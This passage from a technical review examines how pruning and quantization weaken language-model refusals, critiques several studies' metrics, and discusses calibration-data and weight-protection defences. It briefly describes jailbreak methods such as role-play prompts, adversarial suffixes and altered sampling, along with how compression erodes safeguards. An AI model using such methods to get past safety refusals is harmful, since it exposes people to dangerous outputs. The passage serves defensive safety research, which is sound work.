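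### Pruned models lose refusals along with other abilities

Standard pruning reduces refusals more than quantization does in the same models. The table shows results from von Rad and colleagues. "Knowledge" is accuracy on multiple-choice tests as a percentage of the original model's accuracy, and "refusal" is the percentage of misuse prompts (plainly worded harmful requests) that the model refused.

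| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: knowledge | Llama 3.1 8B: refusal | Qwen 2.5 7B: knowledge | Qwen 2.5 7B: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 87.0 | 100 | 91.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 87.1 | 99.0 | 89.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 88.7 | 99.1 | 87.9 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 97.2 | 87.3 | 99.5 | 89.6 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 85.5 | 80.1 | 93.4 | 81.9 |
| Wanda, 50% | 83.7 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 85.9 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 85.2 | 79.4 |
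| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1 | 59.5 | 82.8 | 83.8 |

Across the 14 compressed models in the table, those that keep a larger share of their knowledge also tend to keep a larger share of their refusals, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger conclude instead that performance doesn't predict safety, because they found a correlation of −0.04 across 17 models. They used a broader safety score that averages the refusal of misuse prompts, resistance to jailbreaks and avoidance of over-refusal.

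The jailbreak scores are seriously flawed. Of the 19 values in the jailbreak column, 13 are identical to values in the misuse column, often for a different model, which suggests a copying error. The classifier that judged jailbreak answers agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 examples, compared with 13 of 13 for misuse. In one case, the classifier marked a refusal as harmful because the model had replaced letters with digits, as the prompt had asked.

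Even with correct inputs, an average of this kind can hide a loss. Llama pruned with Wanda to the 2:4 pattern scored 95.7 out of 100 for safety, although its refusal rate on misuse prompts fell from 87.0% to 59.5%. Its score for avoiding over-refusal rose from 57 to 65, which made up for part of the loss. A model that complies with more requests of every kind loses points on misuse but gains them on over-refusal.

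The clearest selective loss in this study was in two smaller versions of Llama that were extensively retrained after pruning. They kept 92% and 95% of the original's knowledge but refused only 36% of the misuse prompts. The retraining may have weakened refusal more than the pruning did.

Removing whole transformer blocks damages refusal more severely. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) deleted 12.5% to 25% of the blocks from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, choosing mainly blocks whose output differed little from their input. The original models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts, and the pruned models refused 29% to 51%.

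All four models lost other abilities as well as safety, keeping at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics and in calling software functions. When Dhoka and colleagues corrected for guessing and ranked six abilities from most to least damaged, safety had an average rank of 5.0, making it one of the more robust. This goes against the hypothesis, but the test was not clean, because the sample used to choose the blocks included 21 examples from a set of safety prompts, which ordinary calibration text would not contain.

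Their safety score is the average of the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the compliance rate on harmless ones, so it too can stay almost the same when a model's behaviour changes. Qwen 2.5 1.5B originally refused 97% of the unsafe prompts and 51% of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.73. After pruning and one form of retraining, it refused 50% and 6%, for a score of 0.72. The new model might be better or worse than the old one, depending on its use.

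Dhoka and colleagues also found that their list of refusal phrases had been missing refusals because Llama 3.2 uses curly apostrophes. After they fixed this, the list agreed with a human on 92% of 240 answers and identified 88% of the refusals.

Classifying responses as refusals, compliance or incoherent text avoids some of these problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, whose targeted deletions were discussed earlier, also compressed the whole LLaVA model in five ways and classified its responses like this. The last column below shows the share of coherent responses that were refusals.

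| Version | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Compliance | Refusals among coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35% |

At 50% sparsity, the conclusion depends on how incoherent answers are counted. If only compliant answers count as successful attacks, the ASR falls from 61% to 56%, and pruning seems to have made the model safer. A phrase list would probably count most of the incoherent answers as successful attacks too, raising the ASR to about 78%. If incoherent answers are excluded, refusals fall moderately, from 39% to 28% of the remaining answers. The losses at 10% to 30% sparsity are smaller but easier to interpret, because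 the model was still nearly always coherent. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* also reports that compressing a smaller LLaVA model reduced its accuracy on ordinary questions about images, so compression probably damaged more than refusal.

### Why some studies find that compression improves safety

Large comparisons of safety after compression appeared in 2024. According to Al Hakim and colleagues, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, by Hong and colleagues, found that quantization was generally safer than pruning and that 4-bit versions of Llama 2 kept or improved their fairness scores. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu and colleagues argued that perplexity is a poor guide to the safety of compressed models. Chhabra and Khalili take both studies to show that pruning reduces safety while quantization has almost no effect on it. The 2026 results support that ranking in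 most cases, but Kadadekar's results on small models suggest that 4-bit quantization can sometimes be harmful.

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that light pruning could make a model refuse more harmful requests. They used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention-layer weights in three chat models with 7 billion weights each. They tested the models with 225 harmful tasks placed inside ten jailbreak prompts, such as one that asks the model to play a forum user with no morals. Llama 2 refused more often as the share of weights removed rose to 20%, with an average increase of 8.5% across five kinds of harm, but at 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna also improved at first, and Mistral hardly changed.

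Hasan and colleagues counted irrelevant or inadequate answers as successful attacks, so incoherent text can't explain the gain. They attribute it to regularisation, meaning that mild pruning makes the model depend less on accidental details, so the story around the harmful task distracts it less. They rule out a loss of understanding because Llama 2 did nearly as well as before on standard tests.

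However, those tests did not measure how well a model follows elaborate instructions, which it must do for a role-play jailbreak to work. Pruning may weaken this ability early. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, Llama 3.1 pruned to 50% with Wanda kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 73% of its score for following instructions. A pruned model might refuse more jailbreak prompts because it has become worse at doing what they ask, and could at the same time refuse fewer plain harmful requests.

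Hasan and colleagues also tried an automated attack that searches for a suffix to stop the model refusing a request, but they tested only ten requests. The attack succeeded on four with the original Llama 2, five at 10% sparsity, four at 20%, none at 30% and four at 40%. They report the result at 30% as statistically significant, but a standard exact test for small samples gives a p-value of about 0.09. The return to four successes at 40% also suggests that the result at 30% was due to chance.

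The effect of quantization also depends on the kind of attack. Al Hakim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Belkhiter and colleagues in which quantized models resisted transferred attacks better but direct attacks worse. A transferred attack is developed on a different model. If its wording was tuned to the exact weights of the original, rounding those weights could make it fail, even if the quantized model is no better at recognising harm. An attacker who can search for a new suffix on the quantized model can tune it to the rounded weights instead.

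How often a model refuses before compression limits what a study can find. Mistral refused almost nothing in some of Hasan and colleagues' categories, so it had few refusals to lose there. A model with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% on plain requests has almost no room to improve, so any visible change will be for the worse.

A small net change in ASR can also hide larger changes in which requests a model refuses. After Chhabra and Khalili pruned Llama 2 with Wanda, its ASR on 100 plain requests went from 16% to 17%. The model may have changed its response to only one request, or to as many as 33 if it began to refuse all 16 it had previously answered and complied with 17 it had previously refused. A developer who needs a model to go on refusing particular requests would have to compare the answers one by one.

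### What happens to the refusal direction

Changes inside compressed models could show why refusal fails, and might give a warning without a full safety test. Most of this work concerns the refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. To find it, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record the activations $x$ at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and subtract the averages:

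$$r_i^{(l)}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[x_i^{(l)}\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[x_i^{(l)}\big]$$

Each layer and position gives one candidate for the refusal direction, and the candidate that works best in two tests is chosen. Removing it from the activations should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

Chhabra and Khalili repeated this search in nine compressed versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In all nine, a single direction still controlled refusal. In four of the five pruned models, however, the best candidate now came from a different layer or token position. In the four quantized models, it came from the same place as before and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original direction (1 means that two directions are identical). The pruned models gave the following results:

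| Pruned model | Source moved? | Cosine similarity | ASR, plain requests (original) | ASR, adversarial suffix (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Wanda on ordinary instructions | Yes | 0.54 | 17% (16%) | 24% (9%) |
| Llama 2, Wanda on refusals | Yes | 0.35 | 17% (16%) | 13% (9%) |
| Llama 2, magnitude | Yes | 0.34 | 60% (16%) | 35% (9%) |
| Llama 3, Wanda on ordinary instructions | No | 0.90 | 4% (1%) | 13% (1%) |
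| Llama 3, Wanda on refusals | Yes | 0.73 | 1% (1%) | 4% (1%) |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization does. Their figures don't fit this explanation well. Of the two Llama 3 models, the one whose direction moved less lost more safety. Of the two Llama 2 models pruned with Wanda, the one with the lower similarity resisted adversarial suffixes better. They give no attack success rates for the quantized models, so their claim that those models stayed safe relies on earlier studies.

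The low similarities may partly result from the comparison itself. When the best candidate moves from layer 14 to layer 12, the calculation compares directions from two different layers, and those directions might differ even in the original model.

Kadadekar's results are even harder to reconcile with this explanation. In every AWQ and GPTQ version, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, even when refusal fell by more than 50 points. The similarity did not distinguish the dangerous versions from the rest, possibly because it ignores length. If harmful requests moved the activations only half as far along the refusal direction as before, the similarity would still be 1, but the model might no longer refuse. Kadadekar suggests measuring this length in future work. The direction could also look intact because the change of program caused some of the lost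 refusals.

Kadadekar tried three other internal measures. Two of them, changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token and changes in how well its confidence matched its accuracy, were useless as warnings. The third compared quantization error in neurons that might be involved in safety with the error in other neurons. The possible safety neurons were the 5% in each tested layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Their quantization error was on average 1.39 times as large as that of the others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

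This fits the idea that standard methods protect safety-related parts of a model less well, but the ratio was about the same in dangerous versions as in the others. It may also have little to do with safety, because choosing neurons by how much their activation differs between harmful and harmless prompts favours neurons with large activations in general, and these could have larger errors for that reason alone. A comparison with equally active neurons that respond alike to both kinds of prompt would help settle this.

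## What the choice of calibration data changes

If compression weakens refusal because the calibration text contains no refusals, the obvious remedy is to add some. When Chhabra and Khalili did this with Wanda, it prevented about three quarters of the increase in vulnerability to adversarial suffixes that pruning otherwise caused. Most research on calibration data concerns other abilities, such as coding and mathematics, but it helps explain how changing the text can protect a behaviour and what drawbacks this may have.

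### How calibration text affects a model

Calibration text affects the scores that Wanda and SparseGPT use to choose which weights to delete. It also determines the corrections that SparseGPT and GPTQ make to the other weights.

Take a single output with two weights, 0.2 and 0.9. Suppose the two input features have activations of 1 and 2 on ordinary text, and of 3 and 1 when the model refuses a request. If one weight has to go, Wanda deletes the first on either text, because its score is 0.2 against 1.8 on ordinary text and 0.6 against 0.9 on refusals. SparseGPT deletes the same weight but then changes the other one:

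| Method and calibration text | Remaining weight | Output on ordinary text | Output on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | Both | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Wanda, either text | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| SparseGPT, ordinary text | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| SparseGPT, refusals | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| SparseGPT, one token of each | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

When SparseGPT is calibrated on refusals, it preserves the refusal output exactly, but its error on ordinary text is five times Wanda's. When the calibration set contains one token of each kind, the result is close to that of calibrating on ordinary text alone, because the surviving feature is larger on ordinary text and errors on it count for more. Refusals can therefore make up half of a calibration set and have much less than half of the influence.

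The calibration text can also change which weight Wanda deletes. If the first weight were 0.4 instead of 0.2, Wanda would delete it after calibration on ordinary text (a score of 0.4 against 1.8) but keep it after calibration on refusals (1.2 against 0.9).

### Average accuracy hides much of the effect

Williams and Aletras were the first to test systematically whether the choice of calibration text matters. They compressed nine models with four methods, using ten calibration sets from each of five sources: two collections of filtered web pages, a mixed pretraining set, news articles and Wikipedia. This produced 1,800 compressed models. Depending on the model, mean accuracy differed between the best and worst of the 50 calibration sets by 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points for SparseGPT, 0.6 to 2.9 for Wanda, 0.9 to 1.6 for GPTQ, and 0.6 to 1.0 for SpQR, a quantization method that keeps unusual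 weights at higher precision.

Williams and Aletras call the variation substantial, while *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (Xu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same results as modest. Both descriptions are fair, because the averages moved by a few points and some individual tasks by much more. When SparseGPT pruned the 7-billion-weight Vicuna model using ten different samples of news articles, the model's perplexity was almost the same each time (12.72, with a standard deviation of 0.18), but its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%.

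The calibration source that gave the lowest perplexity could also give the lowest accuracy. For all six LLaMA and Vicuna models pruned with SparseGPT, calibrating on Wikipedia text gave the lowest perplexity on WikiText, a test set of Wikipedia articles. Yet Wikipedia gave the lowest mean accuracy of the five sources for eight of the nine models.

SparseGPT also needed more calibration text than Wanda, which is expected of a method that fits its corrections to that text. With one calibration sequence, LLaMA 7B had a perplexity of 55.3 after SparseGPT and 12.5 after Wanda. With 128 sequences, the perplexities were 11.1 and 11.6.

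Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, compared C4, the usual web text, with other calibration data. They used Wanda to prune half the weights of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. Mean accuracy on nine tasks fell from 45.4% to 36.6% with C4 and to 38.2% with the Pile, a more varied pretraining collection. With SparseGPT, results for the four pretraining collections they tried differed by less than a point, so SparseGPT is not always more sensitive to calibration data than Wanda.

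Their results also suggest that calibrating on a task may not be the best way to protect it. A task's own data was the best calibration set for only one of the nine tasks. Accuracy on e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, was 55.4% after calibration on e-SNLI and 59.6% after calibration on WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences. However, many of these differences are small, and on several tasks the model scored close to chance or got almost everything wrong, so some calibration sets probably came out best by luck.

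Xu and colleagues found much larger effects when they pruned more of the weights and tested more kinds of ability. They compared calibration data from 15 single sources with a "balanced" set of 128 sequences, a quarter each from general text, commonsense tasks, code and mathematics. They scored each pruned model by retention, the percentage of the original model's score that it keeps. The table gives retention for Llama 3.1 8B after SparseGPT removed 60% of its weights. MetaMath is a collection of mathematics problems with solutions.

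| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Balanced | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

Across four calibration sets, accuracy varied by only 2.85 points on two commonsense tests of the kind that most pruning papers use, or by 3.5 points as a percentage of the original score. On that second measure, code performance differed by 51.9 points between C4 and the balanced set. A developer who calibrated on C4 and ran only the usual tests would not notice that the model could no longer program.

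The choice of calibration data mattered less when SparseGPT removed fewer weights. The balanced set led C4 in mean retention by 4.6 points at 30% sparsity and by 18.8 points at 60%. Even the best model at 60% sparsity lost two fifths of its abilities by this measure, so many users would reject it.

Wanda was less sensitive than SparseGPT to the choice of calibration data. At 60% sparsity, mean retention varied by 4.4 points across calibration sets with Wanda and by 18.8 with SparseGPT. Wanda also varied less at 50%, by 5.2 points across the real-data calibration sets against 17.2 for SparseGPT, although the two methods kept about the same amount with C4 (61% and 62%). This is evidence against the idea that Wanda varied less at 60% partly because it had destroyed so much coding and mathematical ability that little remained to vary. Xu and colleagues suggest that SparseGPT's compensation step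 is responsible for the difference, but note that nobody has established this by changing the ranking and the compensation separately. On Qwen 2.5 7B the gap between the methods was narrower, with the balanced set leading C4 by 13.9 points for Wanda and 23.9 for SparseGPT.

A rough comparison suggests that refusal survives pruning better than coding ability does, although web text contains little of either. Xu and colleagues, who leave safety to future work, pruned Llama 3.1 8B to 50% with Wanda and C4, and it kept 43% of its coding ability and 32% of its mathematical ability. Von Rad and colleagues pruned a Llama 3.1 8B model to the same sparsity with Wanda, and it kept about 90% of its refusals of plainly worded requests. The teams may have used different calibration text and different versions of the model, but the gap is wide. One possible reason is that a badly worded refusal still counts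 as a refusal, whereas a single wrong line can make a program fail.

### Quantization and close decisions

For 4-bit quantization, Williams and Aletras's figures for GPTQ and SpQR show that the choice of text has a smaller effect on average accuracy. AWQ appears to be less sensitive to this choice than GPTQ. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found this in models that write out long chains of reasoning, and recommends AWQ partly for that reason. The finding is consistent with the fact that AWQ makes no corrections. AWQ was not less accurate overall in these tests. On five mathematics, science and programming benchmarks, 4-bit AWQ did better than GPTQ on two of the four sizes of distilled Qwen model and worse on the other two.

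Refusing is a choice between two kinds of response, and average accuracy is a poor guide to whether quantization will change a close choice. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the choice survives. Suppose the original model scores its preferred option at least $\gamma$ higher than any other. If quantization changes every score by less than $\gamma/2$, the preferred option stays the same. Small errors can therefore reverse a refusal only when its margin is narrow.

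Yang and colleagues tested a related decision, whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They quantized eight models to 4 bits with GPTQ and counted how often each gave the same verdict as the original. For some calibration sets they chose examples on which the original model was in doubt, measured by how close the probabilities of its two leading options were:

$$b(x)=1-\big(p_{(1)}(x)-p_{(2)}(x)\big)$$

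They filled the rest of the 128 places with generic text and random questions.

| Calibration set | Same verdict as the original model |
|---|---|
| WikiText only | 74.5% |
| Random questions only | 82.7% |
| 0% doubtful examples | 81.0% |
| 50% doubtful examples | 81.4% |
| 75% doubtful examples | 85.0% |
| 100% doubtful examples | 80.8% |

Yang and colleagues recommend the 75% mixture for decisions of this kind. However, sets with 0%, 50% and 100% doubtful examples did about equally well, and there is no clear reason why 75% should help when 50% does not. With 22 methods in the comparison, chance could account for part of the lead. The improvement from replacing WikiText with random questions is larger and easier to explain, since the test also consists of questions.

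The best calibration set also depended on the goal. On six multiple-choice tests in which every question has an answer, the model calibrated on the 75% mixture agreed with the original model 81.8% of the time, and the one calibrated on the 50% mixture agreed 83.2% of the time. The model quantized with NF4, a 4-bit format that needs no calibration text, agreed 86.4% of the time. With AWQ, the 75% mixture again ranked first on average for the larger models, though generic text preserved the models' probabilities better on some tests. Yang and colleagues mention safety filters as a possible use, but they did not test refusals of harmful requests. A direct extension would calibrate on requests that the original model only just refuses or only just answers.

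### Calibrating on refusals

Chhabra and Khalili compared refusals with ordinary instructions as calibration data for Wanda at 50% sparsity. The refusals were answers by the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to requests from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions. The ordinary set came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers, and contained nothing related to safety. The table shows the ASR for three kinds of attack. "Altered sampling" means the attacker changes how the model picks its words and makes five attempts, with or without the markers that normally surround a user's request.

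| Model | Calibration data | Adversarial suffix | Altered sampling, with markers | Altered sampling, without markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Not pruned | 9% | 0.6% | 27% |
| | Ordinary instructions | 24% | 2.2% | 31.6% |
| | Refusals | 13% | 0% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | Not pruned | 1% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| | Ordinary instructions | 13% | 11.2% | 12% |
| | Refusals | 4% | 7% | 7.6% |

Refusals were the better calibration data in all six comparisons. On plain requests, they made no difference for Llama 2 and only a small one for Llama 3. The test set has only 100 requests. If each suffix result comes from 100 answers, the differences of 11 and 9 points are each about two standard errors. That would be weak evidence from one model, but it is more convincing when the results favour refusals for both models and on nearly every measure.

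Wanda does not adjust the remaining weights, so these gains must come from the choice of which weights to delete. This supports part of the original hypothesis, because Wanda removed more of the weights that help the model resist attacks when its scores came from ordinary instructions than when they came from refusals. It doesn't show that those weights are rarely active, since a slightly larger input during refusals may be enough to raise a weight's score above the cut-off.

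Chhabra and Khalili also computed several suffixes in advance and used the three that worked best, so the results don't show how well the pruned models would withstand an attacker who searches for a suffix on them directly.

Wei and colleagues had earlier run almost the same test. Besides deleting the weights that matter most for refusals, they deleted those that matter least, as any pruning method does when its calibration set consists of refusals. They scored the weights of Llama 2 7B with SNIP and Wanda on only the opening words of each refusal, such as "I am sorry". Deleting the lowest-scoring weights made the model slightly more resistant to attacks that altered sampling or added suffixes than it was before pruning, and its accuracy on standard tasks stayed above 50%. Deleting 10% of the weights at random pushed accuracy below 50% and clearly weakened safety.

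Wei and colleagues suggest that the lowest-scoring weights may undermine safety. The scores don't support this. They are unsigned, so a weight that strongly opposed refusals would score high. A simpler explanation is that some of these weights help the model carry out requests, so removing them makes it comply less often, whether or not the request is harmful. The suffix results are also hard to interpret, because they varied a good deal and the suffixes were again made for the original model.

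### Costs and limits

Chhabra and Khalili used calibration sets that contained either only refusals or none. They did not test mixtures, which a developer would probably prefer, or compare refusals with the web text that most developers use. Dhoka and colleagues used a mixture that included some safety examples, but they made no comparison, so we can't tell from their result whether the examples helped.

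The best available guide to how much safety text a mixture needs is what Xu and colleagues found for code. When code made up a sixth of the calibration set, the pruned model kept 40–44% of its coding ability, depending on what filled the rest. With a quarter it kept 52%, and with half 58%. Going from a quarter to a half therefore gained 6 points in code, but it cost about 8 points in general ability and 10 in mathematics. (They also report that 20% of coding ability remained with no code in the mixture. That figure matches their result for MetaMath alone to two decimal places, and the corresponding figure for mathematics matches their result for Wikipedia, so one of the tables may contain copying errors.)

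If refusals behave like code, a moderate share of them in the calibration data would give most of the benefit. Wanda's formula also supports this, because its score grows with the square root of how often a feature fires. A feature that fires only on refusals therefore gets half its maximum score when refusals make up a quarter of the tokens. These figures are only a guide, because code and refusal may depend on different kinds of weights, and the code results come from SparseGPT at 60% sparsity.

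Chhabra and Khalili measured the loss of utility from calibrating on refusals instead of ordinary instructions. Llama 2's average accuracy over five standard tasks was 59.5% after calibration on refusals and 61.2% after calibration on ordinary instructions. For Llama 3, the figures were 61.4% and 61.7%. The losses look small, but the tasks cover only commonsense, reading and simple science questions. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, tests of this kind did not reveal the collapse of coding ability.

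Calibrating only on refusals could also cause a larger loss of general ability, because refusals tend to repeat the same few phrases. Across their 15 sources, Xu and colleagues found that text with many repeated four-word sequences preserved general ability worse when they pruned with Wanda (a rank correlation of −0.79). Of the 48 associations they examined, only this one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Varied refusals, or a mixture of refusals and other text, might avoid the problem.

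Over-refusal is a more serious gap, because Chhabra and Khalili, like Wei and colleagues, measured safety only on harmful requests. A model could pass the accuracy tests and still refuse ordinary questions in conversation, since those tests mostly compare the probabilities of fixed answers and never require the model to write a reply. Testing the same pruned models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, would show whether calibration on refusals preserves the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just makes it refuse more.

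The evidence also covers a narrow range of harms. Chhabra and Khalili drew both the calibration refusals and the 100 test requests from AdvBench, so their results show protection only for requests similar to those in the calibration set. Li, Su and colleagues found that the sets of weights with high Wanda scores overlap but differ substantially between collections of harmful requests, which suggests that only some of the protection would carry over to other harms. AdvBench is also in English, whereas the largest losses that Al Hakim and colleagues measured after quantization were in Korean and Arabic. If calibration on English refusals favours weights that matter mainly for English, it might not improve refusal in other languages and could even weaken it.

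The tests also don't show whether harmful requests would be enough without the refusals that follow them. Requests alone would be easier to collect, but they might activate the parts of the model that recognise harm and not those that write the refusal. Wei and colleagues computed their Wanda scores using only activations from the response.

Bandari and colleagues made a similar comparison on school mathematics problems. Mean accuracy was 20.5% after calibration on questions alone and 38.0% after calibration on questions with answers. But each question-only sequence held a single question followed by padding up to 2,048 tokens, while the other sequences were full of text. Sequences of only dots did slightly better, at 22.4%, so the padding probably caused most of the gap. A fair test would compare sequences filled with harmful requests with equally long sequences of requests and refusals.

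The refusals used for calibration don't seem to have to come from the model being compressed. Chhabra and Khalili describe only one set of refusals, written by Llama 2, and calibrating on it also helped Llama 3. A developer could therefore try another model's refusals, although Llama 3's own might have worked better.

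## Scoring weights for safety and protecting the high scorers

Adding refusals to a calibration set gives safety more influence on the importance scores, but each score is still an average over refusals and all the other text. A developer can avoid this by scoring the weights separately on refusals and protecting a fixed share of them, the highest scorers, even if those weights matter little on ordinary text.

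Suppose a row has four weights and the developer has to delete two. The table shows the squared error per token that deleting each weight would cause. Wanda ranks the weights by this error.

| Weight | Ordinary text | Refusals | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 52 |
| B | 64 | 9 | 36.5 |
| C | 16 | 1 | 8.5 |
| D | 1 | 36 | 18.5 |

When half the calibration set is refusals, pruning keeps A and B and removes D, although D matters four times as much for refusals as any other weight. Pruning would keep D only if refusals made up more than 70% of the set. If the developer instead reserves one of the two places for the weight that scores highest on refusals, pruning keeps D and A. If the effects of the deletions are additive, the error on refusals then falls from 37 to 10, but the error on ordinary text rises from 17 to 80.

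### Critical Weight Protection

Al Hakim and colleagues, who measured the losses in Korean and Arabic described earlier, apply this idea to quantization. Their method, Critical Weight Protection, has five steps:

1. Take 128 examples from AdvBench, compute the gradient of the loss for every weight, square it and average over the examples. This gives $I_{\text{safe}}$.
2. Do the same with 128 examples from Databricks Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. This gives $I_{\text{gen}}$.
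3. Subtract the second from the first, with a factor $\beta$ that sets how much general importance counts against a weight.
4. Compute a fairness score in the same way. Its loss is the gap between the model's losses on a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped completion of the same sentence, and its general text comes from Wikipedia.
5. Add the two scores, keep the top $k$% of weights at 16 bits, and quantize the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

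$$\text{SafeScore}(w)=I_{\text{safe}}(w)-\beta\,I_{\text{gen}}(w),\qquad I(w)=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right)^{\!2}\right]$$

The squared gradient is the Fisher term $F_{kk}$ from the pruning score $\tfrac12F_{kk}w_k^2$, without the factor $w_k^2$. Leaving out the weight makes sense for quantization, because neighbouring weights share a step size, so a large weight does not usually have a larger rounding error than a small one.

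The subtraction is harder to justify. Suppose one weight has a safety importance of 10 and a general importance of 9, and another has 3 and 0. With $\beta=1$, the first scores 1 and the second scores 3, so the second gets protection first, even though the same rounding error would damage safety more than three times as much in the first. Subtracting is useful for finding weights that serve only safety, which is why Wei and colleagues used a set difference. But a developer who only wants to preserve refusal has no reason to penalise a weight for being useful elsewhere, although AWQ's own scaling may give such weights some protection.

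The formulas also add the fairness and safety scores without rescaling them. If one loss produces much larger gradients than the other, its scores will largely determine the ranking.

### What the safety score measures

AdvBench pairs each harmful request with the opening of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is". Al Hakim and colleagues report computing a cross-entropy loss on AdvBench, but they do not say whether the target text is these openings or a set of refusals. Wei and colleagues used the model's own refusals as the target.

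If the targets are the compliant openings, the score measures how strongly each weight affects the probability that the model starts to comply. Squaring removes the sign, so the high scorers include both weights that make compliance less likely and weights that make it more likely. Protecting both kinds should keep the original balance between refusing and complying, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model safer.

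The choice of target also affects the subtraction. A model that reliably refuses assigns a very low probability to "Sure, here is", which tends to make the loss and its gradients large. $I_{\text{safe}}$ could then be so much larger than $I_{\text{gen}}$ that subtracting $I_{\text{gen}}$ has little effect. That would fit the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where changing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1.5 made little difference.

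### Results by language

The main experiments use $\beta=1$ and keep 60% of the weights at 16 bits. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests in three languages, with the original model's figure in brackets.

| Model | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 92.5 (92.9) | 54.5 (50.9) | 62.4 (57.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 (83.3) | 66.1 (15.2) | 89.1 (31.9) |
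| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.6 (87.1) | 90.1 (81.3) | 89.1 (81.4) |

These results look too good. Keeping weights at 16 bits brings a quantized model closer to the original, so protecting every weight would give Llama about 15% safe answers in Korean, but protecting only the high-scoring weights gave 66%.

Invalid text accounts for part of the rise. In Korean, 58% of the original Llama's answers were irrelevant or not natural sentences, so only 42% were valid, whether safe or unsafe. The protected model must therefore have given valid answers to many requests that the original failed to answer. Rounding fewer weights can't explain that, but a change in the prompt format or in how the program samples answers could. Llama's general scores also suggest such a change. Its answers beat a reference model's 67% of the time before quantization, 72% after plain AWQ and 74% with protection.

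The damage from plain AWQ also looks different when invalid answers are counted. In Arabic, Llama's unsafe answers fell too, from 21% to 11%, but its invalid answers rose from 46% to 64%. A safety score addresses such a general decline only indirectly.

English is a cleaner test, but there was little damage to repair. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, Al Hakim and colleagues generate answers under 49 sampling settings and judge the worst one. Protection lowered the ASR from 14.0% to 10.0% for Qwen (12 fewer harmful answers) and from 9.0% to 7.3% for Llama (5 fewer), but raised it from 8.7% to 9.3% for Gemma (2 more). On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests, the ASR fell by 0.3 to 1.7 points in the three models.

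The tests with smaller protected shares, all on Llama and in English, don't settle whether the score finds the right weights. When the share fell from 60% to 40% and then 20%, the ASR on HEx-PHI went from 7.3% to 7.0% and 6.7%. Either protecting 20% of the weights is enough, or the choice of weights has little effect on the result. A control that kept a random 20% at 16 bits would distinguish the two, but the study didn't include one. The results on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, are another reason for doubt. Accuracy was 75.9% with plain AWQ and 73.8% with 20% of the weights protected, although extra precision should not lower it.

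Al Hakim and colleagues also compared their score with SNIP, which *Q-resafe* (2025) uses to choose weights when repairing quantized models. They conclude that their score is better, but the safety results are mixed. SNIP gave a lower ASR on Do-Not-Answer at all three shares of protected weights, while their score gave a lower ASR on HEx-PHI. In a single test with GPTQ, on Qwen, protecting weights lowered the ASR on HEx-PHI from 15.0% to 13.7%, a difference of four requests. None of these tests measures over-refusal.

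### The cost in memory and sparsity

If a share $f$ of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest take 4, the average is

$$b=16f+4(1-f)=4+12f$$

In a model with 8 billion weights, each bit per weight takes up 1 GB. The protected weights are scattered, so their positions also need storage. In a row of 4,096 weights, a position takes 12 bits. Once more than a twelfth of the weights are protected, marking each weight as protected or not with one bit takes less space than storing positions.

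| Share at 16 bits | Bits per weight | With positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
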